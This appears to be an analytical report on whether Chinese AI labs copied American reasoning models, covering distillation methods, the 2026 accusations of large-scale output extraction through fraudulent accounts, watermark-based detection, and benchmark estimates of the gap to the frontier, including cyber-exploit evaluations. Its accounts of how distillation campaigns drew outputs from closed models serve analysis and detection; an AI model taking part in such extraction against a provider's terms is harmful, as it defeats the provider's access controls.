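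A rough calculation suggests that knowing in advance that the method would work saved DeepSeek little compute. R1-Zero's final run cost about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If DeepSeek had given each full-size attempt a one-in-ten chance of success, it would have expected to need ten attempts costing about $2 million in total, well below the reported cost of V3's final run. Because DeepSeek already had V3, this knowledge probably saved researchers' time more than it saved money, though the calculation leaves out all the smaller experiments.

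How much time DeepSeek saved depends on the starting date. It needed 130 days from o1's announcement, but eleven and a half months from DeepSeekMath. OpenAI has not said how long its own work took, but Reuters reported in November 2023, ten months before o1-preview, that an internal project called Q* could solve school-level mathematics problems. DeepSeek may have drawn encouragement from those reports. But it was clearly working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before it could have known about o1, so the 130-day figure overstates the speed of the replication.

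The strongest support for Altman's argument is that six companies released reasoning models within six months of o1-preview. Some must already have been working on the idea, but it is unlikely that all six would have finished so close together without a common signal. Half were American, so the argument applies to Google, xAI and Anthropic as much as to DeepSeek.

Altman's word "copy" is too strong, though, because OpenAI had hidden the method and DeepSeek had no original to work from. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek in January 2025 and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, and he was one of the few people able to compare the two methods.

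### Publishing the recipe

R1 was the first model at o1's level to come with both its weights and an account of its training. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* points out that users could also read R1's full chain of thought, whereas o1 and its successor o3 hid theirs. DeepSeek's defenders go slightly too far when they say that, even if o1 came first, DeepSeek was the first to tell everyone how to build such a model. Ai2 had already published a complete recipe for verifiable rewards, and Moonshot published its method on the same day as DeepSeek.

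Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes how R1's release let teams download and adapt advanced reasoning that had been available only through closed services. DeepSeek also reported its failed attempts, which saved others from repeating them.

Publishing a method contributes to knowledge, but it is different from inventing one. If OpenAI had published o1's method in September 2024, DeepSeek's paper might have looked like a careful reimplementation with a few improvements. Part of R1's originality therefore depends on OpenAI's secrecy. DeepSeek still deserves credit, because a company that keeps a method private gives others nothing to build on and has little reason to complain when someone else publishes it first.

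### Grading R1

In capability, R1 is a reimplementation, since its scores were close to or below those of OpenAI's earlier o1. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, a difference of less than one of the year's 30 problems. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from China. On the 2025 problems, which came out after R1's release, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%. R1 was slightly ahead on one set of programming problems, but well behind on short factual questions, where it scored 30% against 47%.

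The method deserves a higher grade, though "improvement" is safer than "new method." GRPO is an improvement, and rewards from fixed rules were already public. R1-Zero has some claim to being a new method because DeepSeek skipped the worked examples, let the reasoning chains grow to tens of thousands of tokens, and showed that reasoning at o1's level could emerge from this combination. Nobody had published that result before, and it was more surprising than most improvements, but it came from using a known mechanism on a much larger scale.

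| Model | Method | Capability | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Impossible to grade from the public record | New direction | Scores, two charts and sample chains |
| Tulu 3 | Improvement | Not new | Weights, data and code |
| Kimi k1.5 | Improvement | Reimplementation | Method |
| R1 | Improvement, close to a new method | Reimplementation | Weights and method, the first at o1's level |

OpenAI gets the highest grade for capability because o1 started the race. It gets no grade for method, although its researchers may well have invented everything that DeepSeek later published. DeepSeek was still using GRPO in 2026 to train the specialist models behind V4, and its paper *DeepSeek-V4* credits both o1 and R1 with establishing reasoning models.

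## Testing whether capability was copied from another model

DeepSeek's reasoning method works without OpenAI's outputs, but a developer with its own working method can still train on a competitor's answers. American companies and officials accuse six Chinese developers of doing this. There is fairly good public evidence of who sent requests to American models, but weaker evidence on whether the answers were used in training, and almost no evidence on how much capability that training would have added.

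### Forms of distillation

In distillation, the model that learns is the student and the model it learns from is the teacher. In the simplest form, a developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions and trains the student to predict them, much as pre-training has a model predict web text. For each token w that the teacher wrote, training reduces:

loss = −log pₛ(w)

Here pₛ(w) is the probability the student assigned to that token. A teacher that shows its chain of thought is more useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the answer.

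A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities, pₜ, gets more out of every token:

loss = −sum over all possible tokens w of pₜ(w) × log pₛ(w)

SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) explains what Moonshot allegedly did with the example of a teacher model that assigns 90% probability to one word and 8% to another. The text alone would usually show the student model only the likelier word, while the probabilities would also show that the other was a reasonable second choice. But companies that sell access to closed models return text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so a Chinese developer that distilled Claude almost certainly worked from its written answers.

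DeepSeek did have the probabilities of the specialist models behind V4. Its way of merging them, in which the student writes the answers itself, is called on-policy distillation. Training reduces the disagreement between student and teacher:

loss = sum over w of pₛ(w) × log(pₛ(w) / pₜ(w))

A token adds 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, to the loss if the student assigns it a 50% probability and the teacher 5%, and adds nothing if the two probabilities match. A student trained only on a teacher's text learns from good partial answers but isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides that training.

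Moonshot used a similar procedure for K3 with nine specialists, according to research notes on K3 published on Hugging Face.

### What the accusers have published

All the formal accusations in the table date from 2026.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | A description of employees' activity, without volumes |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Volumes, targets and the kinds of records used to identify each company |
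| 23 April | White House | Unnamed entities, mainly in China | A general description |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Volume and dates |
| 22 July | White House science adviser | Moonshot, over K3 | None |
| 8 September | Three US security agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Lists of the American models each company allegedly used |

In a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). The News International quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of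 data through OpenAI's service in 2024, the year DeepSeek was building V3.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot's requests also covered data analysis and images, while DeepSeek's covered reasoning and the grading of answers.

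Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. If those records are accurate, they are strong evidence of who sent the requests, although outsiders cannot check them. They are weaker evidence of how the answers were used. The case against MiniMax is the strongest on this point, because Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing fitted the company's product plans. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

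Anthropic also concludes that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it offers no measurement to support this claim. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Lawfare notes that Google had earlier described a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

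The White House's April memorandum named no company (Defense One, 2026), but the September advisory did. In it, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that DeepSeek allegedly used twelve American models and Moonshot eighteen.

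According to the summary in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), DeepSeek's distillation campaign supplied training data for V3 and R1. The models it used include Claude 3.7, three later versions of Claude, two previews of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. All eight came out after R1. They could have contributed to the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but not to the original versions, which moved share prices in January. Only the GPT-4 variants on the list could have contributed to those.

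### Denials

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

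China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the charge about K3 on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its spokesperson said the accusations lacked any evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry did not name any of those companies.

DeepSeek gave its most specific answer earlier, during the *Nature* review of its R1 paper. Guo and colleagues told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's pre-training text came from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. They described this as unintentional. V3's pre-training data ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released a reasoning model.

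Both parts of DeepSeek's statement are plausible. By 2024 any large collection of web text contained ChatGPT's answers, and American developers collected the same pages. But the statement is about OpenAI's models and predates Anthropic's claims about Claude, so it does not address the 150,000 exchanges.

### The charge about Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He did not publish the information. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates of the two releases left enough time for distillation.

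*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocking the idea that K3 was copied from Fable. Xian wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. But Fable 5 was available earlier. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic's letter of 10 June came two days before restrictions on the model, so at least five weeks passed between its first release and K3's.

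Five weeks is still too short to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but distillation would come afterwards, in post-training. If Moonshot had collected 3.4 million exchanges from Fable, as many as Anthropic counted in February, and each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb for compute, one training pass of K3 over those tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed V3's chips reached in practice, that is about 3,500 chip-hours, or less than two hours on 2,048 chips. Collecting and cleaning the data would take much longer than training on it, but five weeks could be enough.

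Xian's argument therefore shows that Moonshot did not build K3 from Fable's outputs alone, but few of Moonshot's critics need to claim that it did. The argument doesn't rule out that some of K3's final training used those outputs. The agencies repeated the charge in September, again without releasing the underlying data, so anyone outside the US government has to take it on trust.

### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

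Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so the table uses an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange. It compares the totals with the 33 trillion tokens used to pre-train V4-Pro and the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used in a late stage of R1's post-training.

| Accused company | Exchanges | Tokens | Share of V4-Pro's pre-training | Multiple of R1's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
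| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.02% | 4 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.08% | 16 |
| All three | 16 million | 32 billion | 0.1% | 20 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 28.8 million | 58 billion | 0.17% | 36 |

The assumption fits the agencies' description of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which implies roughly one to a few thousand tokens per exchange. Even if exchanges were ten times longer, as long coding sessions could be, the February total would be only 1% of V4-Pro's pre-training text. That is too little to pre-train a large model, but for post-training it gives MiniMax and Alibaba an enormous supply and Moonshot a large one.

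DeepSeek's share is small. A typical model writes 63 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests once, so 300 million is about what five rounds of testing would produce. Volume alone is not enough to distinguish distillation from ordinary evaluation, so Anthropic relies on the content of the requests. Token counts can also understate the effect of distillation. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers, and a grade a few tokens long can steer reinforcement learning on an answer many thousands of tokens long. Anthropic could also count only requests that it detected and that went to its own models.

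Paying for distilled data would hardly change V3's $5.6 million figure, which the agencies call misleading because it excludes the true cost of that data. Fortune (2026) gives Fable 5's price as $50 per million output tokens, far more than GPT-4 variants cost in late 2024. At that price, DeepSeek's 0.3 billion tokens would cost $15,000, and all 32 billion would cost $1.6 million.

The purchase price leaves out the cost of creating the teacher model. If the agencies mean that cost, they are right that V3's figure excludes it. A follower could also save on expertly labelled examples, for which American developers pay millions of dollars, according to AI Proem.

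### What a student gains

Distillation can greatly raise a model's scores, and DeepSeek published some of the best evidence for this. It ran reinforcement learning on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and separately trained the same model and some smaller ones on about 800,000 examples from R1's data.

| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
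| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | R1's examples | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | R1's examples | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | R1's examples | 28.9% |
| R1, the teacher | Reinforcement learning and supervised examples | 79.8% |

With the same starting model, learning from R1 led to a score 25 points higher than reinforcement learning did. This is the most direct support for the replication view because it shows that a follower with access to a stronger model's reasoning can skip much of the work. But none of the student models matched R1, and the smaller ones scored well below it.

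A useful set of examples can also be very small. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), researchers at Stanford and other institutions collected 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model on them took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. A thousand examples contain very little mathematics, so the model must already have learned most of what it needed in pre-training, and the examples taught it to reason at length. So even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could matter if they contained good reasoning.

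On-policy distillation is even more efficient. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 compares two ways of further training an 8-billion-parameter model that initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in about 17,900 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen model raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. But Alibaba could do this only because it had the teacher's probabilities, so the tenfold saving is weak evidence of what anyone could achieve by distilling Claude.

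Distillation doesn't transfer every capability well. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of factual accuracy, coding and problem-solving showed little or no improvement on tasks that the examples didn't cover well. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge, and the researchers concluded that improving the base model was the more promising way to catch up.

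The two sets of results are compatible because a strong base model can gain a lot from a small number of good reasoning examples, while a weak one mostly learns to sound better. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios suggested in April that distilled models rest on "fragile foundations". That description fits the 2023 imitations, but it is doubtful for V4 or K3, whose developers pre-trained their own very large base models.

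A model trained on another model's output doesn't easily pick up its hidden traits either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), researchers including Anthropic staff gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only when both had started from the same base model or closely matched ones. Moonshot and DeepSeek train their base models from scratch, so they could acquire from Claude only what its text contains.

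### Looking for traces in the finished model

Anyone can download V3 or K3 and look for signs that it was distilled from another model. The simplest sign is that the model misidentifies itself. Soon after V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Distillation would produce this error, but so would training on web pages that contain ChatGPT's replies. In December 2023, Google's Gemini Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, and few observers concluded that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

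Writing style is another possible sign of copying. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported in 2025 that its classifiers attributed 74% of R1's texts to OpenAI. Such classifiers can only match a text to the model families they cover, and they cannot show how a resemblance arose. *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models*, a wider comparison from the same year, combined tests of how models identify themselves with tests of how similar their answers are. It found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Because it flagged most of them, it does little to show whether Chinese developers copied more than others.

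A watermark would be much better evidence. The teacher's developer uses a secret key to mark about half of all possible tokens at each position, and makes the model choose marked tokens slightly more often. Someone without the key notices nothing. A student trained on the text picks up the same preference, and the key's owner can count the marked tokens in the student's output. In 10,000 tokens, chance alone would give about 5,000 marked ones, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. A count of 5,200 or more, at least four standard deviations above that, would happen by chance about once in 30,000 trials.

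Researchers at Meta showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a test can detect when a student model was trained on another model's watermarked outputs, even if only 5% of its training text is watermarked. But the American company must have watermarked its outputs before the student's developer collected them, and none of the accusers has published such a result for a Chinese model. The weights of V3 and K3 are public, so a company that had used a watermark could run the test without permission.

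### K3's weakness at hacking

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models on a test of writing software exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so training data built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking. K3 could then match Claude in ordinary programming and still fall far behind in hacking.

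This is an ingenious argument, but several other explanations fit the same result. A follower might lag at writing exploits anyway, because it takes long chains of difficult steps. Moonshot may have spent little of its post-training budget on hacking. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared K3 with abilities that ordinary customers never see. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored lower than K3, but this doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because the agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too.

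Suppose the chance of such a weakness is 80% if Moonshot relied heavily on Claude and 60% if it did not. Someone who thought the two equally likely should, on seeing the weakness, raise their estimate of heavy reliance only from 50% to 57%. A better test would compare K3 with a model of similar general ability whose developer certainly had not used Claude. If that model were much better at hacking, the result would strongly support The Decoder's explanation. The support would be even stronger if K3 were weak in every subject that Claude's filters block and strong in neighbouring subjects that they allow.

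### Whether copying rules out innovation

Kratsios wrote in the April memorandum that there is "nothing innovative" about extracting and copying American innovations, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. That is correct as a description of distillation alone, but applying it to the companies assumes that distillation accounts for their main achievements.

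Many of the techniques that made Chinese models cheap could not have come from an American model's answers. A customer can't tell from Claude's answers how Anthropic stores its key-value cache or which optimiser it uses. DeepSeek published its smaller experts in January 2024, GRPO in February and latent attention in May, before late 2024, when the agencies say the distillation campaigns began. Moonshot's changes to Muon and DeepSeek's constraint on hyper-connections came later, but others can check the published formulas and ablations behind them.

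Just Security claims, more cautiously than Kratsios, that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". It also concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a given campaign adds. Nothing in the public record contradicts this claim. Z.ai's large budget for experiments suggests that most of its progress did not come from the answers of other companies' models, but it does not rule out their use in post-training.

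The accusation therefore bears mainly on capability. If a developer trained on Claude's answers, part of its model's skill in coding or reasoning counts as copied, and the model's benchmark scores overstate what the developer's own methods achieved. On the published evidence, the case for this is strongest for MiniMax, weaker for Moonshot, and weakest for the original V3 and R1. After Moonshot's K3 came top of one of Chatbot Arena's coding rankings, The Information quoted Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of the company that runs the rankings, as saying that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance only by learning from American ones. A model that outperforms the one it learned from must have gained some of its skill elsewhere, but users' preferences on one kind of task are narrow evidence.

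American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune reports that the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, and that the programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi is distillation in the technical sense. But Moonshot had released K2.5's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and its terms forbid the use it describes.

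Permission matters for deciding whether anyone was wronged, but not for deciding whether a capability is new. Several of the experts Shen quotes argue that distillation is not theft of intellectual property because a model's outputs have no copyright, and American developers themselves face lawsuits over the books and articles they trained on. Still, a model that gets its reasoning from another company's answers has copied that reasoning, whether it was built in China or the United States.

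## Measuring the distance to the frontier

Tests can measure a model's skill even if some of it came from another company's answers. The gap to the frontier is usually given in months, and estimates for 2026 vary widely. One estimate puts Kimi K3 little more than a month behind, while unconfirmed minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting put that company 12 to 18 months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people choose and how they convert scores into dates.

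### Turning scores into months

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, so it is a forecast. Published figures are usually for the backward-looking lag.

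Even that is awkward to calculate, because models come out weeks apart and rarely get the same score. In July 2026 K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, the average of several tests that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models. Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, had 56, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days before, had 60. The frontier passed 57 somewhere between those two releases, so K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Another method is to fit a smooth curve through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. That gives a longer lag of 2.9 months, because K3 did better than the trend in earlier Chinese models suggested.

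scaling01 then repeated the calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 estimated its score from early results at 155.5. This put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 months by the fitted curves. The same model on the same day was therefore three or four times further behind on one index than on the other.

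The true uncertainty is wider than either range. scaling01 gives a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2 for K3's score. By Epoch AI's (2026) scores for American models, GPT-5.2 Pro had passed the bottom of that interval seven months before K3's release, and GPT-5.5 had reached the top less than three months before it.

The lag also depends on whether it is measured from a model's announcement or its release. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, at 145.1 and OpenAI's o3 at 146.8. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and began selling access to it in April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking came out 10.5 months after the announcement and 6.7 months after the release.

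Neither date is when OpenAI finished the model. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release on 7 April. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models in mid-2026, and that their longer safety testing adds about a month to the real distance. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, so outsiders can only guess at the real distance.

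### CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro

The most carefully documented estimate is the one that CAISI made for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a version of item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the students are models and the questions are benchmark tasks:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and p is the chance that the model solves the task. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best reproduce the results, which came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. This lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests.

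CAISI reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model CAISI tested, scored 1,260. The gap is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times (3^2.3) as high. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. If V4 Pro had a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 would have 58%. If V4 Pro had a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 would have 99%, so easy benchmarks make models look alike.

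To estimate the lag, CAISI fitted straight lines to the scores of the leading American and Chinese models over time. The Chinese line ran about eight months behind. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months. The benchmarks in its technical report implied a smaller one. CAISI calculates that they put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI's results show where the difference comes from. Two of its nine tests are held-out benchmarks: PortBench, which has a model rewrite a program in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

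| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests, average | 98% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

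On the six public tests in the last four rows, V4 Pro averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. On the two held-out tests, V4 Pro averaged 45% and Opus 4.6 averaged 62%.

One explanation is that V4 Pro was trained on the public questions or very similar ones. But GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern, scoring 92% on the mathematics contests and 41% on PortBench. The public tests mostly consist of short questions that good models usually answer correctly, while PortBench requires a long piece of work. V4 Pro may therefore be weak at long, unfamiliar tasks, even if it never trained on the public questions. The table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because GPT-5.4 mini's developer could have trained it on public questions too.

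CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running V4 Pro properly. It also ran the model on rented American chips instead of through DeepSeek's service, so DeepSeek never received the questions.

The choice of weights still matters. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, although hacking and abstract puzzles have only one test each among the nine. Those two tests and PortBench, which is half of the software area, make up 50% of V4 Pro's result and are its three lowest scores. Weighting all nine tests equally would cut their share to a third and probably shorten the lag. A single capability score is also a poor summary of a model with abilities as uneven as V4 Pro's.

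Token limits may also have lengthened the measured gap. CAISI allowed one million tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking challenges and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. It says the limit is probably one reason its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. A limit penalises models that use many tokens to solve a problem, which is reasonable for measuring how efficiently a model works but less so for measuring what it can do at all. Finally, nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, because its questions must stay private for the test to be useful.

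### Other estimates

Epoch AI's index also places models and benchmarks on one scale, but it fits each benchmark's overall score instead of the result on every task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line with capability except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard to tell models apart. Because the method needs only published scores, Epoch AI can cover far more models than CAISI, but any score gains from training on public test questions also raise a model's place on the index.

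On this index, American companies developed every model at the frontier from 2023 through December 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones on average. This doesn't prove that the lag nearly halved, because the newer figure compares open models with closed ones and leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private.

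Epoch AI also puts the average gap in 2026 at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out eight and a half months apart, so the gap looks twice as long when measured by OpenAI's releases. The two measures can differ partly because a sudden improvement by the leaders opens a gap in points at once, while the lag in months starts small and grows over time.

*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) summarises tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measured only cyber skills. On 70 tests of narrow skills, V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was larger on a simulated attack on a company network, which requires combining many skills over a long sequence of steps. GLM-5.2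 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not a leading model for cyber tasks even then.

AISI and CAISI then tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the same simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, but the best American models did so 20 times on average.

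These are large gaps, but K3's overall cyber score comes from the 41 browser tasks alone, so the institutes give it a wide margin of error. They also had to limit the number of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model before releasing its weights. They did not give K3's lag in months.

The smallest reported gap comes from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which uses ratings based on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The 39-point gap is about 2.7% of the lower score, but that percentage means little because the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's rating would raise the percentage to about 8% without changing anything about the models.

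On the usual form of this scale, the 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or 56%, of the time. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, which implies that voters would have preferred GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. Chinese models have caught up in giving answers people like. But most people can't judge whether a long proof or a large program is correct, so the votes are weaker evidence on the hardest tasks, where the other tests find the largest gaps.

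### From K3 to K3.1 Pro

Since July, the best evidence on general ability has come from Artificial Analysis, which tests new models within days. Its index put both K3 and K3.1 Pro close to the leaders when they came out. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, fourth overall. Within about two weeks its score had dropped to 46, although the model had not changed.

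| Date in 2026 | Leading American score | Best Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 |
| Mid-July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, 61 | Kimi K3, 57 |
| Late October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 (possibly not the top score) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 |
| Early November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |

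The April scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the 24 July scores are from its *Opus 5* (2026), and the November scores are from two snapshots of its *LLM Leaderboard*. In the later snapshot, K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth, and Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max scored 43.

K3.1 Pro fell because Artificial Analysis replaced the set of tests in its index, as it does regularly. In June it upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to long tasks with tools. The scores of existing models also change. Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained two points between July and September. For this reason, Raschka (2026) records the date with every score he copies from the index. Press accounts that rank K3.1 Pro fourth and lists that rank it twelfth can both be accurate.

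The change of tests moved GPT-6 Astra from two points behind K3.1 Pro at the launch to 11 ahead on the new version. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives 15% of the weight to Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing. Moonshot reports scores on that test of 38% for K3.1 Pro and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. If Artificial Analysis got similar results, this one test explains 4.5 of the 11 points. A set of tests with less science would be more favourable to K3.1 Pro, and it is hard to say which mixture is right.

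The new version can't be used to calculate an exact lag for K3.1 Pro either, because it omits older models, such as Opus 5, that might also have beaten K3.1 Pro's score of 46. Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, scores 50, so the lag is at least 1.7 months.

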